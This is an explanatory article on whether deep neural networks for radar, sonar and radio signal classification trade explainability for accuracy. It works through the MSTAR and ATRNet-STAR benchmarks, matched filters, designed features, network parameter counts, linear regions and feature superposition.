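# The performance-explainability trade-off in deep neural networks for target recognition and signal processing

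## Target recognition, signal classification and the claimed trade-off

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses a computer to classify a detected object from sensor data. The sensor may be a radar, a sonar or a camera, and the class may be a type of tank or ship. Signal classification is a similar task for radio, where the class is usually the modulation, the way a transmitter varies its wave to carry data. For decades engineers wrote the recognition rules by hand. Over roughly the last ten years, deep neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples, have taken over much of the work and improved performance. People can explain much less about how a network reaches its answer than about how the older systems did, and many authors treat this as a trade-off between performance and explainability.

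### From echo to class label

*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports a test of a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had developed for military image analysts. The test used radar images taken from an aircraft in the autumn of 1995 at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The vehicles on the ground included a T-72 tank with fuel drums on its rear. The system shows all its steps, and a person can follow the last one.

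The aircraft carried a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An antenna small enough to fly gives a blurred picture of the ground, so a SAR records echoes from many points along the flight path and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo from a patch of ground (its magnitude) and the returning wave's position in its cycle (its phase). Many recognition systems discard the phase and keep only the magnitude, as a grey image. The radar can produce these images "day or night, in adverse weather", according to Sandia's *SAR Fact Sheet*, but they look little like photographs. Metal corners reflect the wave straight back and appear as bright points, smooth surfaces that face away return almost nothing, and the tank casts a dark shadow on its far side. If the tank turns, the bright points move. An analyst may need months of training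 and years of practice to tell vehicles apart in these images, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026).

Detection comes first. The scene covers square kilometres and the tank is some two dozen pixels long, so a fast program looks for pixels that are bright for their surroundings. A common rule flags a pixel when

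(x − μ) / σ > T

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clutter (radar return from the surroundings) in a ring around it, and T is a threshold. Because the rule adjusts to the local clutter, the share of clutter pixels it flags by mistake stays about the same on bright and dark ground, hence the name constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector. A high T misses tanks. Novak, Owirka and Netishen, in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, worked with 339 targets and 5 square kilometres of clutter, and needed a threshold so low that it also let in a high density of false alarms.

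Discrimination removes most of these. The system cuts a small image, called a chip, around each candidate and measures simple properties such as length, width and diameter. It combines these measurements into a score for how closely the object resembles a target, then discards candidates with low scores. Researchers also studied which properties to use. Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka, in *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, examined fifteen from four organisations.

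Classification assigns the surviving chip a vehicle type. The Lincoln Laboratory system stored 72 reference images, or templates, for each of ten vehicle types, one for every five degrees of rotation. It computed the mean squared difference between the chip and each template and chose the type with the smallest difference, or "unknown" if nothing fitted well. Of 255 images of the T-72 with the drums, it labelled 216 as T-72 and 39 as unknown, using T-72 templates made from a different tank. The analyst saw the chip, a confidence value and the best-matching templates side by side, so anyone who doubted the label could compare the chip with the templates that had produced it.

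A deep network usually replaces this last step, taking in a chip and producing one score per class. Some networks also do the earlier steps, and the vocabulary has changed along with them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that "detection" once meant only the first search but now often includes discrimination.

Sonar and radio data both reach a network as grids of numbers. In sonar, an underwater microphone records sound pressure over time. A computer splits the recording into short stretches and measures the energy at each frequency in each stretch. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The steady hum of a ship's machinery shows up as lines, and a network can process the picture as it would a radar chip. A radio receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves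 a quarter of a cycle apart, which yields two numbers at each instant, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q. Together they give the wave's strength, √(I² + Q²), and its phase. A sample with I = 0.6 and Q = 0.8 has strength 1 and a phase of about 53 degrees. If a transmitter signals by switching between four phases, its samples cluster around four points, and noise spreads them out. The network receives the raw samples as a grid with one row for I, one row for Q and a column for each sample.

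### What a convolutional network computes

The basic part of a neural network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive or zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Other functions can replace the max. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the final scores are hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep.

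In a convolutional network, most units take input from a small patch. A filter of, for example, 3 × 3 weights slides across the chip and produces one output at every position, so the same nine weights can respond to a bright corner wherever it lies. These outputs form a map called a channel. Each layer has many filters, each producing its own channel, and the next layer's filters combine those channels over a wider patch of the original image. The last layer produces one score s per class. The probability of class k is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one.

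Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random values, or at values left over from training on other images, and a program shows the network a batch of labelled chips. It measures the error with a loss L, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Calculus then gives the slope of L with respect to every weight, and the program moves each weight a little way downhill:

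w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

This procedure, with a small step size η, is gradient descent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used a refined version to train a current network on radar chips, with a starting step size of 0.0001 and batches of 128 chips. After thirty passes through about 3,300 chips, or a little under 800 rounds of adjustment, the network labelled 99.1% of the test chips correctly. Every weight can be inspected after training, but there are a great many of them. Ramirez and colleagues report up to 89 million for SARATR-X, a family of networks trained on SAR images.

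### Measuring performance

Performance is how well a model does its task on test data, which it did not see in training. The usual measure for classification is accuracy, the share of test samples the model labels correctly. Accuracy should be compared with chance, since random guessing gets 10% right with ten equally common classes and 2.5% with forty. A confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, shows which classes the model confuses, such as whether it mistakes tanks for other tanks or for trucks.

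Accuracy is nearly useless for measuring target detection, because almost every pixel is background and a detector that never reports a target would still be right almost every time. Engineers instead report the detection rate, the share of real targets found, at a fixed false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the detection threshold changes.

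Zhou and colleagues would judge a SAR system on four criteria, which do not include explainability: accuracy, adaptability to new conditions, robustness to disturbance, and efficiency.

### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Most published accuracy figures for vehicles in SAR images are based on data from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force. The T-72 at Redstone was part of this programme, which made a second collection in 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The usual public version has ten classes: two tanks, two armoured personnel carriers, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image chip shows a vehicle at its centre, on grass, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

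The standard test, or standard operating condition (SOC), trains on 3,671 chips taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and tests on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Two degrees is a small change, and deep networks now score about 99%. The harder tests are called extended operating conditions, which Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) set out in the tutorial *MSTAR extended operating conditions*. In these, the test images differ from the training images in having a steeper viewing angle of 30 or 45 degrees, another version of the same vehicle, added noise, a partly hidden target or coarser resolution. Only a few of the ten classes have chips at the steeper angles.

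Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, found more than 17 variants of the standard MSTAR test and more than 33 of the extended tests in the literature, so two papers that both report MSTAR scores may have run different tests. They also list a worse flaw, which is that a classifier can identify the target's class from the background alone.

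ATRNet-STAR is meant as a successor. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) hired 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, and imaged them from a drone in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They used two radar bands, four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received wave) and viewing angles from 15 to 60 degrees, and placed the vehicles off-centre in the image chips. Shaya notes that the often-quoted total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The public release has 97,375 separate chips.

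Liu and colleagues tested ten classification networks in two standard settings and five in which one condition changes. The best accuracy in each setting was as follows.

| Setting | Training data | Test data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 types | random 70% of chips | remaining 30% | 96.4% |
| Standard, 50 types | a smaller sample plus MSTAR | similar conditions | 85.2% |
| Changed scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 33.6% |
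| Changed viewing angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% |
| Changed vehicle orientation | 0–60° | 60–360° | 29.0% |
| Changed radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Changed polarisation | one | the other three | 84.6% |

SARATR-X has the top score in the first row, 96.4%, but the same kind of network gets 19.5% on changed scenes. The 96.4% probably also overstates the network's accuracy, because the 40-type standard setting splits its data at random. Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle at neighbouring orientations are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. An accuracy figure for a radar network therefore means little unless we know which conditions changed between training and test.

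### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Terminology for explainability is inconsistent. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) define explainability as the capacity to make a model's decisions understandable, and interpretability as the degree to which people can understand its internal mechanisms and link them to real-world concepts. They acknowledge that some authors use the two words interchangeably. They also cite a scheme that divides explainability into interpretability and fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Radar researchers add further variants, and "post-hoc interpretability" is a common name for methods that leave the model itself no easier to understand.

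From here on, explainability is the broad term for how far a person can learn why a model gives its outputs, whether from the model itself or from an added explanation. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. One example is a short decision tree that checks whether a target is longer than six metres and then whether it has a turret. The template matcher used on the T-72 is also more or less interpretable. A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, even with full access to its weights. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished model's output produced by a separate method, such as a heat map over the chip marking the pixels that most influenced the label.

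An interpretable model's explanation is its own computation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. A post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong about the model, which is why fidelity matters. A model with readable inputs can still be uninterpretable. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) criticises networks that take in physically meaningful measurements alongside the radar image but process them through opaque hidden layers.

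### The claim, and who wants explanations

The claimed trade-off is that the best-performing models are generally the hardest for people to understand, so anyone who insists on an understandable model must accept lower performance.

The first sentence describes models built so far and the second describes what could be built, so evidence for the first does not settle the second. A DARPA chart helped make the idea of a trade-off familiar. Garouani and colleagues describe a debate in which one side accepts the inverse relationship and the other holds that it is uncommon in practice. In radar, the readable template matcher scored 93.9% in 1997 and networks score about 99% today, but this gap is not sound evidence of a trade-off because the tests differ. The older test used a different set of vehicles and included two that the system had to reject as unknown, which the standard MSTAR test does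 not require.

People want explanations for different reasons, and developers want them to find faults. *Perspective on Explainable SAR Target Recognition* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls the opacity of deep networks a bottleneck for reliable use and discusses explanation as a way to understand, diagnose and improve a model. Developers must also fix the faults they find, and an explanation may not help with that. In an example from Garouani and colleagues, the explanation reveals that a model recognises trucks by their drivers but gives no hint of how to retrain it.

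Testers who must certify a system have a harder task, because they have to vouch for it in conditions that nobody has measured. The MSTAR test chips have been public for decades, so a high score on them is weak evidence about performance at a new site. If testers could show that the score depends on the vehicle and not on the grass around it, they would have better reason to expect it to hold at the new site.

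Operators must decide whether to rely on a particular output. Xu, Jia and Qin (2025), in *Explainable underwater target recognition models*, see deep learning's black-box nature as limiting its trustworthy use in high-risk work at sea. Operators also have little time. The Lincoln Laboratory system was part of a project that aimed to let two analysts and a supervisor report on a scene within five minutes, a task that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty. At that pace, an explanation has to be about the image chip on the screen and readable in seconds, as the matching templates were.

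## Where the accuracy of deep networks comes from

Some detection problems have an exact best solution that a person can follow from start to finish. The textbook case is a signal whose shape the engineer knows in advance, such as a radar's own pulse coming back as an echo. The receiver delivers N samples, x₁ to x_N, which contain either noise alone or noise plus the signal s₁ to s_N. Suppose the noise is white and Gaussian, meaning that the noise in each sample is independent of the rest and follows a bell curve with variance σ². The best detector is then the matched filter. It multiplies each received sample by the corresponding sample of the expected signal, adds up the products, and reports a detection if the sum exceeds a threshold γ:

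T = x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x_N s_N > γ

Let E be the signal's energy, the sum of its squared samples. With noise alone, T varies around zero with variance σ²E. With the signal present, it varies around E with the same variance. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the false-alarm probability P_FA is Q(γ/√(σ²E)). Solving this for γ gives the detection probability:

P_D = Q(Q⁻¹(P_FA) − √(E/σ²))

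If E/σ² = 16 and the false-alarm probability is 0.001, the detection probability is P_D = Q(Q⁻¹(0.001) − √16) = Q(3.09 − 4) = Q(−0.91), or about 0.82.

No network can beat that figure under the same assumptions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate comes from a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data with the signal present divided by their probability without it. Here the logarithm of that ratio is (T − E/2)/σ², which rises whenever T rises, so a threshold on T is the same test. A network with a single unit could learn to equal the matched filter. If its weights are s₁ to s_N and its constant is −γ, its output is positive exactly when T exceeds γ. A plot of those weights would be recognisable as the pulse, so this problem has no trade-off between performance and explainability.

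### When the signal model is wrong

The result depends on knowing both s and σ. Suppose the pulse is a sine wave that comes back 60 degrees out of phase with the expected one. This halves the signal's contribution to T, since cos 60° = 1/2, and the detection rate falls to Q(3.09 − 2), or about 14%. An engineer who expects the phase to be unpredictable would correlate the samples with both a sine and a cosine and use the combined strength of the two sums. That detector finds about 66% of the signals at the same false-alarm rate, whatever the phase, and is nearly as easy to understand as the original.

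By contrast, a wrong noise level changes the false-alarm rate. If the true σ is 1.5 times the assumed value, the threshold is too low and that rate becomes Q(3.09/1.5), about 0.02, or twenty times the intended rate.

Engineers can correct a model like this if they can specify what varies. The CFAR detector does so by estimating the clutter around each pixel, but Zhou and colleagues describe how its own assumptions fail. A large estimation window may cover two kinds of terrain and mix their statistics, while a small one contains too few pixels for a stable threshold. Designers have fitted sea clutter with a series of more flexible distributions, but no single formula fits the abrupt changes at city edges, in crowded harbours and in mountains. A detection network can learn such changes from examples. It is hard to tell from the review how much this improves detection, because its table of results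 compares networks only with one another.

The template matcher from Lincoln Laboratory also belongs to this family. For a given chip, the template with the smallest squared difference is the one with the largest sum of products with the chip, minus half the template's energy. The system's 720 templates were thus a bank of matched filters with a correction for energy. Choosing the nearest template is the best possible rule if every chip is one of the templates plus white Gaussian noise and all templates are equally likely. Real chips don't meet these conditions. Speckle, the grain that appears in a SAR image when echoes from many small reflectors within a pixel add or cancel, grows with the brightness of the pixel. A turned turret or an open hatch moves bright points to places where no template has them.

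### Designed features

When nobody can supply the whole signal, a designer can look for a few measurements that differ between classes and stay steady otherwise. Radio offers a compact example in the fourth-order cumulant, an average of fourth powers with the part due to lower powers subtracted. Write each radio sample as a complex number x = I + jQ and scale the samples so that the mean of |x|² is one. One such cumulant is

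C₄₂ = mean(|x|⁴) − |mean(x²)|² − 2

Consider three common modulations. BPSK switches between two opposite phases, QPSK switches between four, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of strength and phase laid out as a four-by-four grid. Without noise, their values are:

- BPSK: 1 − 1 − 2 = −2
- QPSK: 1 − 0 − 2 = −1
- 16-QAM: 1.32 − 0 − 2 = −0.68

A simple classifier can apply two thresholds to the signal's scaled fourth-order cumulant, choosing BPSK below −1.5, QPSK between −1.5 and −0.84, and 16-QAM above −0.84. It needs no training data. Gaussian noise has a fourth-order cumulant of zero, so it does not shift the expected value, provided the designer allows for the noise power when scaling. Rotating all the samples by the same unknown angle does not change the cumulant.

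The rule fails when the receiver's tuning is slightly off. The samples then rotate steadily during the recording, so mean(x²) for BPSK becomes zero instead of having magnitude one. Its cumulant becomes 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, the same as for QPSK, and the classifier consistently mistakes BPSK for QPSK. A designer can correct the tuning before computing the cumulant, but this adds another stage that may fail. Adding classes can also require many more samples. The value for 64-QAM is −0.62, only 0.06 from that of 16-QAM, whereas QPSK and 16-QAM are 0.32 apart. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, separating 64-QAM from 16-QAM takes about 27 times as many samples as separating 16-QAM from QPSK, if their scatter is similar.

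Sonar designers can use the way a ship's broadband noise swells and fades as its propeller turns. A four-bladed propeller at 120 revolutions a minute turns twice a second and passes eight blades a second, so the spectrum of the noise's loudness should have lines at 2 and 8 hertz. A sonar operator can name both lines and say what machinery produces them.

Radar designers have tried a wider range of features. Zhou and colleagues sort the classification features into four families, each with its own weakness:

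- Statistics of pixel brightness are quick to compute, but they suffer from noise and changes of orientation.
- Texture measures, which record how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, suffer from speckle.
- Scattering-centre models describe a vehicle as a set of reflecting points with physical properties, and they have difficulty with complicated targets and poor data.
- Contours and other structural features suffer when something hides part of the vehicle.

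All these designs reduce thousands of numbers to a few. This is harmless when the few numbers form a sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information in the data about the class, as T does for a known signal in white Gaussian noise. The cumulant is not sufficient, because signals that differ in other ways can have the same cumulant, and a classifier that receives only the cumulant cannot tell them apart. Designers of the older systems also chose the features and the classifier separately, so the features did not automatically improve in response to classification errors.

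### Learned features and their weights

Training a convolutional network sets its features and its classifier together. Gradient descent adjusts the filters in every layer, including the first, to reduce the error in the class scores. The designer still decides the number and size of the filters, but does not have to specify what any of them should respond to. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen et al., 2016) gives this as the reason for replacing hand-designed features on radar image chips. Its network, A-ConvNet, is small enough that its parameters can be counted by hand.

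The network's input is a greyscale chip of 88 × 88 pixels. Each filter has one weight per patch position for each input channel, plus one constant. After each of the first three layers, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, a step called pooling that needs no weights.

| Layer | Filters | Weights per filter | Weights and constants |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | 416 |
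| 2 | 32 | 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 | 12,832 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 × 6 × 32 = 1,152 | 73,792 |
| 4 | 128 | 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 | 204,928 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 | 11,530 |
| Total | 250 | | 303,498 |

All the network's parameters except the 250 constants are weights. The patch of the image chip that affects one output grows from 5 pixels across in the first layer to 14 in the second, 36 in the third, 72 in the fourth and 88 in the last, which covers the whole input. Each of the 128 fourth-layer filters therefore responds to an arrangement of third-layer patterns over most of the vehicle and its shadow. Some of these filters may correspond to a recognizable feature, such as a gun barrel at a certain angle, but training does not require this. It also keeps filters that respond to mixtures of patterns with no name, if they reduce the error.

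This freedom gives the network its advantage over a list of designed features. It can use weak regularities that no expert thought to measure, combine them in too many ways to write out, and weight each one by its effect on the final label. The same freedom also leaves it with 303,248 connection weights that nobody chose for a reason, and people cannot explain its decisions by examining those weights.

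Designers still build knowledge of the sensor into the network's layout. *Architecture design of deep convolutional neural network for SAR target recognition* reports better results on radar images with large filters, which reduce the influence of strong speckle, whereas networks for photographs usually do well with 3 × 3 filters. A-ConvNet's filters are mostly 5 or 6 pixels wide. The choice of filter size is easy to explain, even though the filters' weights are not.

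A network with 303,498 weights is small by current standards. The largest SARATR-X network has 89 million, almost 300 times as many. In *Exploring Characteristics of Neural Network Architecture Computation for Enabling SAR ATR*, Melzer, Severa and colleagues tested 53 networks, and their results bear on whether more weights improve accuracy. They trained each network on MSTAR and separately on SAMPLE, whose training images come from computer models of vehicles and whose test images come from a real radar. For many of the networks, they also searched automatically over training settings such as the step size, trying 1,000 to 1,200 combinations. Some of the results after that search were as follows.

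| Network | Weights and constants | MSTAR accuracy | SAMPLE accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ShuffleNet-V2 0.5x | 352,666 | 98.62% | 91.38% |
| SqueezeNet | 731,146 | 97.64% | 79.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7,166,938 | 99.95% | 90.71% |
| ResNet18 | 11,178,378 | 99.59% | 92.49% |
| AlexNet | 58,299,082 | 94.10% | 82.60% |
| VGG11 | 128,811,658 | 99.54% | 95.54% |
| VGG19 | 139,621,066 | 99.80% | 90.33% |

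Melzer and colleagues conclude that enlarging a network within its family reliably improves accuracy on photographs but not on radar images. They suggest that the small size of radar data sets is one reason. For example, VGG11 does better than the deeper VGG19 on SAMPLE. The smallest network in the study also beats AlexNet, which has 165 times as many weights, on both tests. However, the best SAMPLE score, 96.88%, came from a network with 442 million weights, so size may still matter.

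These scores are all somewhat too high, as the researchers warn, because they used the test images to choose the training settings. The ranking is still informative. A network with a third of a million weights scores within about one and a half points of the best on MSTAR, so most of the weights in the larger networks are not needed for that level of accuracy. Even the smaller network, though, has far too many weights for anyone to follow by reading them.

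### Designed against learned features

Melzer and colleagues note that earlier neural networks for radar often performed worse than traditional methods, before training procedures improved and computers became faster. Networks began to outperform traditional methods during the 2010s, and the clearest experiment from that period comes from radio.

O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2018), in *Over-the-Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, compared deep networks trained on raw I and Q samples with a strong baseline built on the older approach. For the baseline, they computed moments, cumulants and other expert features from each recording and passed them to boosted trees, a large collection of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. In one experiment with eleven modulations and a million examples, each 1,024 samples long, the best network reached 99.8%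 accuracy on strong signals and the boosted trees reached 94.6%. The network also reached the same accuracy as the trees with about 5 decibels less signal power, or roughly a third as much.

That is a real gap, but both models were difficult to interpret. An engineer can name every feature that enters the boosted trees and still be unable to follow the sum of so many trees. The experiment measures how much accuracy learned features gained over a strong classifier that used designed features, not how much accuracy a person would give up for a model simple enough to follow, such as the three-way cumulant rule.

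Networks can also skip intermediate steps that a designer would need. *Classification of Radio Signals and HF Transmission Modes with Deep Learning* (2019) describes four networks that label the transmission mode of a shortwave signal directly, instead of first finding its modulation and then working out the mode from that and other measurements. The best network reached 98% accuracy on 18 modes. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from learning the features, though, without results from a designed-feature classifier on the same recordings.

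For radar, Zhou and colleagues collected published accuracy scores on the standard MSTAR test, favouring papers that used the same training and test sets. Six traditional methods from 2001 to 2015 scored between 90.00% and 97.18%, while six deep-learning methods from 2016 to 2025 scored between 98.52% and 99.95%. A-ConvNet, at 99.13%, misclassifies about 0.9% of image chips, compared with 2.8% for the best traditional method.

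That best traditional method dates from 2001, the same year as the lowest score in the table. It treats each pixel as a Gaussian variable whose spread depends on the vehicle's type and orientation, so it is similar to a matched filter but models speckle more realistically. It comes within two percentage points of A-ConvNet, while a support vector machine, a general-purpose classifier from the same year, scored 90.00%. A better signal model could therefore already provide much of the improvement that people credit to deep learning, at least on this easy test.

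The figures come from the original papers, whose set-ups differ. Some of the deep-learning entries also combine learned features with designed ones, and part of any MSTAR score may come from the background instead of the vehicle. Unequal tuning is also a problem, because settings can matter more than the choice of method. In experiments by Melzer and colleagues, the network SENet154 scored 17.17% on SAMPLE with settings chosen by hand and 91.97% with settings found by automatic search. A fair comparison would give the older methods a similar search, but readers can't tell from a table of published scores whether anyone did this.

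Two later radar experiments do little to settle where the accuracy of deep networks comes from. Stewart-Burger (2023), in *Classification of Synthesised ISAR Images of Small Complex Targets*, simulated radar images of small objects, including a drone and a cruise missile, and added noise. A capsule network, in which small groups of units jointly represent a part and its properties, outperformed logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour matching. It also outperformed a plain fully connected network, so the layout of the network mattered as well as the use of one. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues on ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 vehicle types, includes ten networks but no classifier that relies on designed features alone, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the two approaches.

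The evidence from sonar is less exact. Xu and colleagues credit deep learning with a significant advance in underwater acoustics, but this is a reviewer's judgement, not a measured difference between two classifiers on the same recordings. The radio result makes a similar gain plausible because ship noise also has structure that is hard to specify. But the sea changes a sound before it reaches the microphone, and a radio experiment cannot show how well a network's learned features work after that change.

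### Where the gap is small

In heavy noise, the same limit on accuracy applies to every method, whether its features are designed or learned. For two equally likely signals whose samples lie a distance d apart, in white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best possible accuracy is 1 − Q(d/2σ). This is 99.9% at d = 6σ but 60% at d = 0.5σ, only ten points better than guessing. A network's advantage over designed features can also shrink when signals are very strong, because a good designed feature may already separate the classes almost perfectly. The largest gains from a network should therefore lie between these extremes, or wherever the designed features have lost information that the raw data still contain.

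Training on clean images does not guarantee that a network will come near the limit in noise. A public reimplementation of A-ConvNet, *AConvNet pytorch*, reaches 99.34% on the standard MSTAR test, close to the original's 99.13%. At a simulated noise level of 1%, it scores 98.64% and the original 91.76%; at 10%, they score 84.54% and 75.84%, respectively. The reimplementation trains on slightly larger patches, which may account for some of the difference.

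Simple designed comparisons remain useful inside these systems for the same reason. The capsule network in Stewart-Burger's thesis also redraws its input, and it marks the target as unknown if the redrawn image matches the original poorly. Measuring that match with a normalised correlation, in effect a matched filter that ignores overall brightness and contrast, was more resistant to noise than using the mean squared difference. The combined system scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, for two known and two unknown classes when the signal was at least about four times as powerful as the noise.

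Scarce data also narrow the gap between deep networks and designed classifiers. A matched filter and the cumulant rule need no training examples, whereas A-ConvNet has about 110 weights for each of its 2,747 training chips. (The 3,671-chip version of the MSTAR training set adds more examples of the T-72 and the infantry fighting vehicle.) Liu and colleagues varied the amount of training data in their 50-type test and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of chips, so each halving of the data lowered it by about the same number of points. A designed classifier should match the network once the training set is small enough, but their experiment did not include one, so it does not show how small.

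Assumptions built into a network can partly make up for a lack of training data. In the 40-type test by Liu and colleagues, the convolutional ResNet18 scored 90.6%, while the vision transformer ViT, whose design relies less on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, scored 76.4%, even though both started from weights learned on other images. Liu and colleagues had to freeze some of the transformers' early layers because training every layer led to overfitting, where a model fits its training chips too closely and does worse on new ones.

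More training data of the right kind also improves accuracy. HiViT, another transformer, scored 86.8% in the same test, while SARATR-X, which has the same architecture but was first trained on unlabelled radar images, scored 96.4%. This extra training added almost ten points, more than the gap between the best traditional method and the best network on MSTAR.

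## Why the weights of a trained network are hard to read

A-ConvNet's 303,498 parameters fit in a file of a little over a megabyte. A person reading one number per second could finish in three and a half days and still not know which weights make the network classify a chip as a T-72. All the numbers are available to read, so the difficulty must come from how they combine. This difficulty has several causes, which differ considerably in how much they explain.

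### A different template for every piece

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output for each class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. That sum applies until some unit switches on or off. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses the number of pieces to measure how complicated a function the network can compute.

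The network is readable for a single chip. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes how to trace the units' states layer by layer and recover the exact weights that apply to one input. For A-ConvNet, the result would be an 88 × 88 picture per class, which one could compare with Lincoln Laboratory's templates. But a slightly different chip can switch some of the units, and then different weights apply.

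The pieces are easiest to count with two inputs, because each unit in the first layer then switches along a straight line in a plane. The first line cuts the plane in two, which adds one piece. The tenth line can cross all nine earlier lines, which divide it into ten segments. Each segment splits an existing piece in two, so the tenth line adds up to ten pieces. Ten units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 pieces.

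Depth multiplies the pieces because a layer can fold its input. Take a single input x between 0 and 1, and combine two units like this:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

The result, t(x), rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The inputs x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 each give 0.4, so the next layer gives the same output for both, and any bend it makes at 0.4 appears at each of these inputs. Feeding t(x) into a second copy of the same layer gives four straight pieces. Ten such layers have twenty units in total and give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whereas twenty units in a single layer give at most 21. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that, in general, L layers of n units can produce nᴸ pieces from one input.

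With two inputs, a layer of ten units can fold each axis into five, which maps 25 patches of the plane onto the same area. A second layer of ten units can then divide every patch into 56 pieces. Montúfar and colleagues proved that the best choice of weights gives at least 25 × 56 = 1,400 pieces, compared with 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 for the same twenty units in one layer. The number of pieces can't exceed 2²⁰, or about a million, because each piece needs its own pattern of units that are on and off.

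A-ConvNet applies each filter at many positions, so one chip sets 172,800 of these switches. This gives an upper limit of 2^172,800 linear pieces, which is too large to be useful. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its theory and experiments suggest that trained networks also stay far below the exponential maximum.

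A function with many pieces can still be easy to understand. The ten-layer network above has 1,024 pieces, yet "fold the line in half ten times" describes it completely. Piecewise linearity therefore explains why no single template can represent a trained network, but not why people can't follow its units layer by layer, as they can follow the folds.

### Features that share units

A radar network would be easier to follow layer by layer if each unit stood for one thing, such as a gun barrel or the edge of a shadow. In networks trained on photographs, some units do, but others, called polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that ordinary training can produce superposition.

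Their model is small enough to work by hand. It receives n features, each a number for how strongly some property is present, and must squeeze them through a hidden layer of m units, where m is smaller than n. A matrix W does the squeezing, so the hidden layer holds h = Wx, and each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The same matrix, turned on its side, recovers the features:

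x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the constants b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data with five features and two hidden units. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

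An example with three features in two dimensions shows why this works. The features' directions are 120° apart and have length one, and b is zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −½.

| Features present (x) | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

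The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU removes its negative interference with the other two. When two features are active, the network recovers each at half strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if all three are equally active, they cancel, and no decoding method can then distinguish the full input from an empty one.

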